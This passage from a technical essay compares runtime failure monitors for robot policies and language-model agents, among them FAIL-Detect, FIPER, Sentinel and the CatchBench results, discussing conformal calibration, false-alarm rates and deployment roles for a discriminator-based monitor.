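- It covers false alarms only. A score that was pure noise would satisfy it and catch almost nothing. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, note that a guarantee of catching failures would need failed runs for calibration as well.
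- It needs enough runs. With ten, k exceeds 10 for any δ below 1 in 11, so the strictest possible limit is about 9%.
- It holds on average over many possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 19 good deliveries, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%.
- It applies only to conditions like those of the calibration runs. A new carpet or a software update can break it.

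Many scores also rise and fall at predictable points in a task, so a fixed threshold can be too strict at some moments and too lax at others. A conformal band instead uses a threshold that changes over time. The engineer splits the successful runs into two groups, uses one to calculate the average score at each time step, and records the most that each run in the other group rises above that average. The same ranking rule, applied to these maximum rises, sets the width of the band. If the engineer instead set a separate threshold for each time step so that 5% of good runs exceeded it at that step, many more than 5% may exceed it at least once, because different runs can do so at different times.

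### Monitors built for robots

FAIL-Detect, built by Xu and colleagues, combines a conformal band with a score learned from successful data alone. The best of the several scores they compared, logpZO, uses a network that transforms ordinary observations into Gaussian noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from the centre of the noise distribution, and its distance from the centre is the alarm score. Another score, random network distillation, uses a network trained on successful data to predict the outputs of a second network with fixed, random weights. The prediction errors grow on unfamiliar inputs.

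Neither score uses a comparison policy, so both are closer to measuring typicality than a density ratio. A perfect typicality score would flag driving over the flower bed as rare, but the discriminator's score doesn't.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. With the best score for each test, accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Choosing the best score after seeing the results inflates these figures somewhat.

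The real-robot tests also showed the limits of the guarantee. When the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes flagged every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. Shortcut features are a problem for purpose-built monitors too, since the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, instead of the camera images.

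#### Requiring two warnings

Römer, Kobras and colleagues designed FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, to avoid alarms on harmless novelty. It sounds an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is also uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity by applying random network distillation to the policy's internal summary of the scene.

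To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many possible next movements from the policy and uses entropy to calculate how scattered they are. Variance would be misleading, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side produces two very different movements, but the policy isn't uncertain if all its samples fall neatly into those two groups. FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window. Using single steps instead caused far more false alarms, while adding up scores from the start of the run made the alarm much later.

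The table shows averages over the five tasks tested, which ranged from stacking blocks to folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the longest possible episode.

| Alarm needs | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings | Separate for each step | 92% | 65% | 30% |
| Both warnings | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
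| Both warnings | Fixed conformal | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either warning | Fixed conformal | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either warning | Conformal band | 98% | 18% | 8% |

The first row shows the version that Römer and colleagues compare with other monitors, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee covers the second row in principle, but the alarm there went off on 16% of successful runs, above the permitted false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%. Many test runs took place under deliberately changed conditions, to which the guarantee doesn't apply. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs to train the detector and set its threshold, although the proof requires separate ones.

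Accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair. Römer and colleagues chose each monitor's window and type of threshold based on its performance across these same tasks, so all the monitors probably did better than they would on a new task.

#### Checking plans and progress

Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, runs two detectors in parallel. The first, STAC, detects erratic behaviour. The policy plans several steps ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC samples many plans each time and measures how much their distribution over the overlapping steps has changed since the previous round. The second detector is a vision-language model that assesses from a video of the run whether the robot is making progress.

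The two detectors complement each other. On tests in which the robot mostly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing, adding the second detector to STAC raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93% and the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. With a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and gave one false alarm in ten successes. Catching all ten is encouraging, but a detector that catches 74% of failures would still do so 5% of the time.

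The same experiments directly tested resemblance as an alarm, using three detectors that compared the robots' observations with those from successful runs. When the researchers changed the size of a box that two robots had to close, all three detectors flagged every successful run. On another task, pushing a T-shaped block, a detector of this kind did well because unusual observations happened to coincide with failure. A discriminator whose score mostly reflects resemblance could also do well on one task and raise false alarms on another, and a test on a single task would not show which case applied.

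Published figures also depend on who runs the comparison. Agia and colleagues measured STAC's accuracy on the T-shaped block at over 90%, while Römer and colleagues measured 71% using the same data. Across their five tasks, Römer and colleagues measured 68% for STAC, 69% for logpZO and 78% for their own monitor. A discriminator would probably also do well in tests run by its own designers.

#### Learning from recorded failures

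Other monitors learn directly from failures, and Xu and colleagues describe several designs. One trains a value function alongside the policy to estimate from the current state whether the run will succeed. Another trains a classifier on a compressed summary of what the robot has recently seen. A third predicts how the scene will develop and then classifies the prediction, which could give more warning.

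These monitors learn the distinction that a safety engineer cares about, but they need labelled failures and may miss new kinds. One project that Agia and colleagues mention used about 100,000 labelled episodes to teach a vision-language model to recognise success. In Bastola and colleagues' driving tests, the network trained on crash labels missed about half of the anomalous drives. A discriminator may offer a middle ground between the two approaches, because it learns from the policy's actual mistakes without anyone labelling them.

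#### The same monitors in routine service

This table applies the earlier formula to the published detection rates, assuming that 1% of runs fail.

| Monitor and test | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, separate threshold for each step | 92% | 35% | 2.6% |
| FIPER, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 4.3% |
| Sentinel, closing a box | 100% | 13% | 7.2% |
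| Sentinel, pushing a real chair | 100% | 10% | 9.2% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two monitors. Routine conditions might cause fewer false alarms than tests designed to be difficult, but more than nine out of ten alarms would be false in every row. A discriminator doesn't have to be perfect to compete with these monitors, but matching them would not make it suitable for automatically stopping a reliable robot.

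### Run length and language-model agents

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, also need monitors. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on two collections of recorded runs. SWE-Gym contains 376 attempts to fix software, half of which failed, and tau-bench contains 660 attempts by four models at customer-service tasks, 55% of which failed.

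One of the detectors, ECOD, needs no labels and flags runs whose features have unusually high or low values. A much simpler comparison method predicts the outcome from run length alone, using a flexible curve fitted to labelled outcomes. The table gives AUROCs for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| Detector | Uses labels | SWE-Gym, first quarter | SWE-Gym, whole run | tau-bench, first quarter | tau-bench, whole run |
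|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOD | No | 75.6% | 76.5% | 54.6% | 55.5% |
| Run length only | Yes | 79.4% | 82.4% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| All structural features | Yes | 80.8% | 81.4% | 63.5% | 66.5% |

Run length may explain why ECOD does well on SWE-Gym. Failed runs there tended to be shorter, so a detector could score well without detecting any mistakes. On tau-bench, where length is a weaker predictor of failure, ECOD performs close to chance.

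The figures for the first quarter are not evidence of early warning either. Zhao and colleagues define a quarter relative to the run's final length, so the first quarter has 10 steps in a 40-step run and 20 in an 80-step run. The size of the excerpt therefore reveals how long the run will be, which is information a live monitor wouldn't have.

The benchmark also includes an adversarial detector, though not one from imitation learning. PyGOD's *GAAN* pairs a generator with a discriminator, and its anomaly score combines reconstruction error with the discriminator's confidence that the data are real. On SWE-Gym, one training run reached an AUROC of 85.0%, the highest in that comparison. The average over 20 random starts was 77.4%, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points, so a single run could easily mislead an engineer.

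Much of that average came from run length. GAAN's score had a rank correlation of −0.74 with the number of steps, so shorter runs looked more anomalous. When Zhao and colleagues compared only runs of equal length, the AUROC averaged 65.2%. Some signal seems to remain, although this comparison used only 262 pairs of runs. On tau-bench, the average over 20 starts was 51.4%.

### What a discriminator would have to beat

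These results suggest that a fair test should compare the discriminator with three other monitors. The first is elapsed time, which requires the least computation. Random network distillation is a natural second, because it learns from the same demonstrations and needs no negative examples. The third is a measure of the policy's own uncertainty, such as disagreement between several policies. If the discriminator can't outperform these, an engineer has little reason to accept its dependence on checkpoints and negative examples.

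The engineer should calibrate every monitor on the same successful runs, with the same permitted false-alarm rate, and put equal effort into tuning each monitor's window. The next step is to run the final policy again and record how many failures each monitor catches and how much time its alarms leave for a person or a backup system to act. The engineer should report false-alarm rates separately for successes under familiar and changed conditions, because a monitor that flags every detour can still have a low average rate.

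Comparing which failures each monitor catches is more informative than comparing the percentages they catch. Suppose that, among 50 failures, the discriminator alone catches eight and random network distillation alone catches two. If the two monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time, so the engineer would need more failures to be confident that the discriminator was better. The eight failures that only the discriminator caught would still be worth examining, because a monitor that is no better overall can catch kinds of failure that others miss.

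### Three possible roles

A discriminator used as the only alarm would have to detect every important kind of failure early enough to prevent harm. FIRE's long windows and mixed results don't support using one this way, even though its discriminator had the benefit of some outcome labels. It might be defensible for a slow task where stopping is always safe and the few failures are well understood, provided the discriminator has caught all of them in staged tests.

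As one input among several, it would need to add information that the other detectors lack. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of failures and raise false alarms on 10% of successes, and their errors are independent. With 1% of runs failing, combining them gives:

| Alarm needs | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector | 96% | 19% | 4.9% |
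| Both detectors | 64% | 1% | 39% |

If both detectors must agree before the alarm sounds, the discriminator can block a correct warning. For example, a discriminator score of 0.5 could prevent the alarm even if a bump sensor's readings suggested that the robot was in the flower bed. Sounding the alarm when either detector fires avoids this but adds the discriminator's false alarms on detours. Combining detectors also helps less if both learned from the same demonstrations, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. It is safer to use the discriminator to trigger a closer check, such as one by a slower vision-language model, while collision sensors can still stop the robot on their own.

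Offline triage is the least demanding role. The score only decides which recorded runs a person reviews first, so a late warning is acceptable and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. The monitor whose alarms were real only 7.5% of the time would be useful for this. A reviewer who checked its 1,070 flagged runs would find 80 failures, compared with about 11 in a random sample of the same size.

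The reviewers would still need to watch some unflagged runs, or they would see only the kinds of failure that the discriminator already detects. In this example, 20 failures remain among 8,930 unflagged runs. A random sample of 500 would contain about one of them on average and have a 32% chance of containing none. Finding no failures in a sample that size is weak evidence that the discriminator has missed nothing, so reports from staff and recipients, such as a complaint about a crushed flower bed, would remain an important way to find failures.
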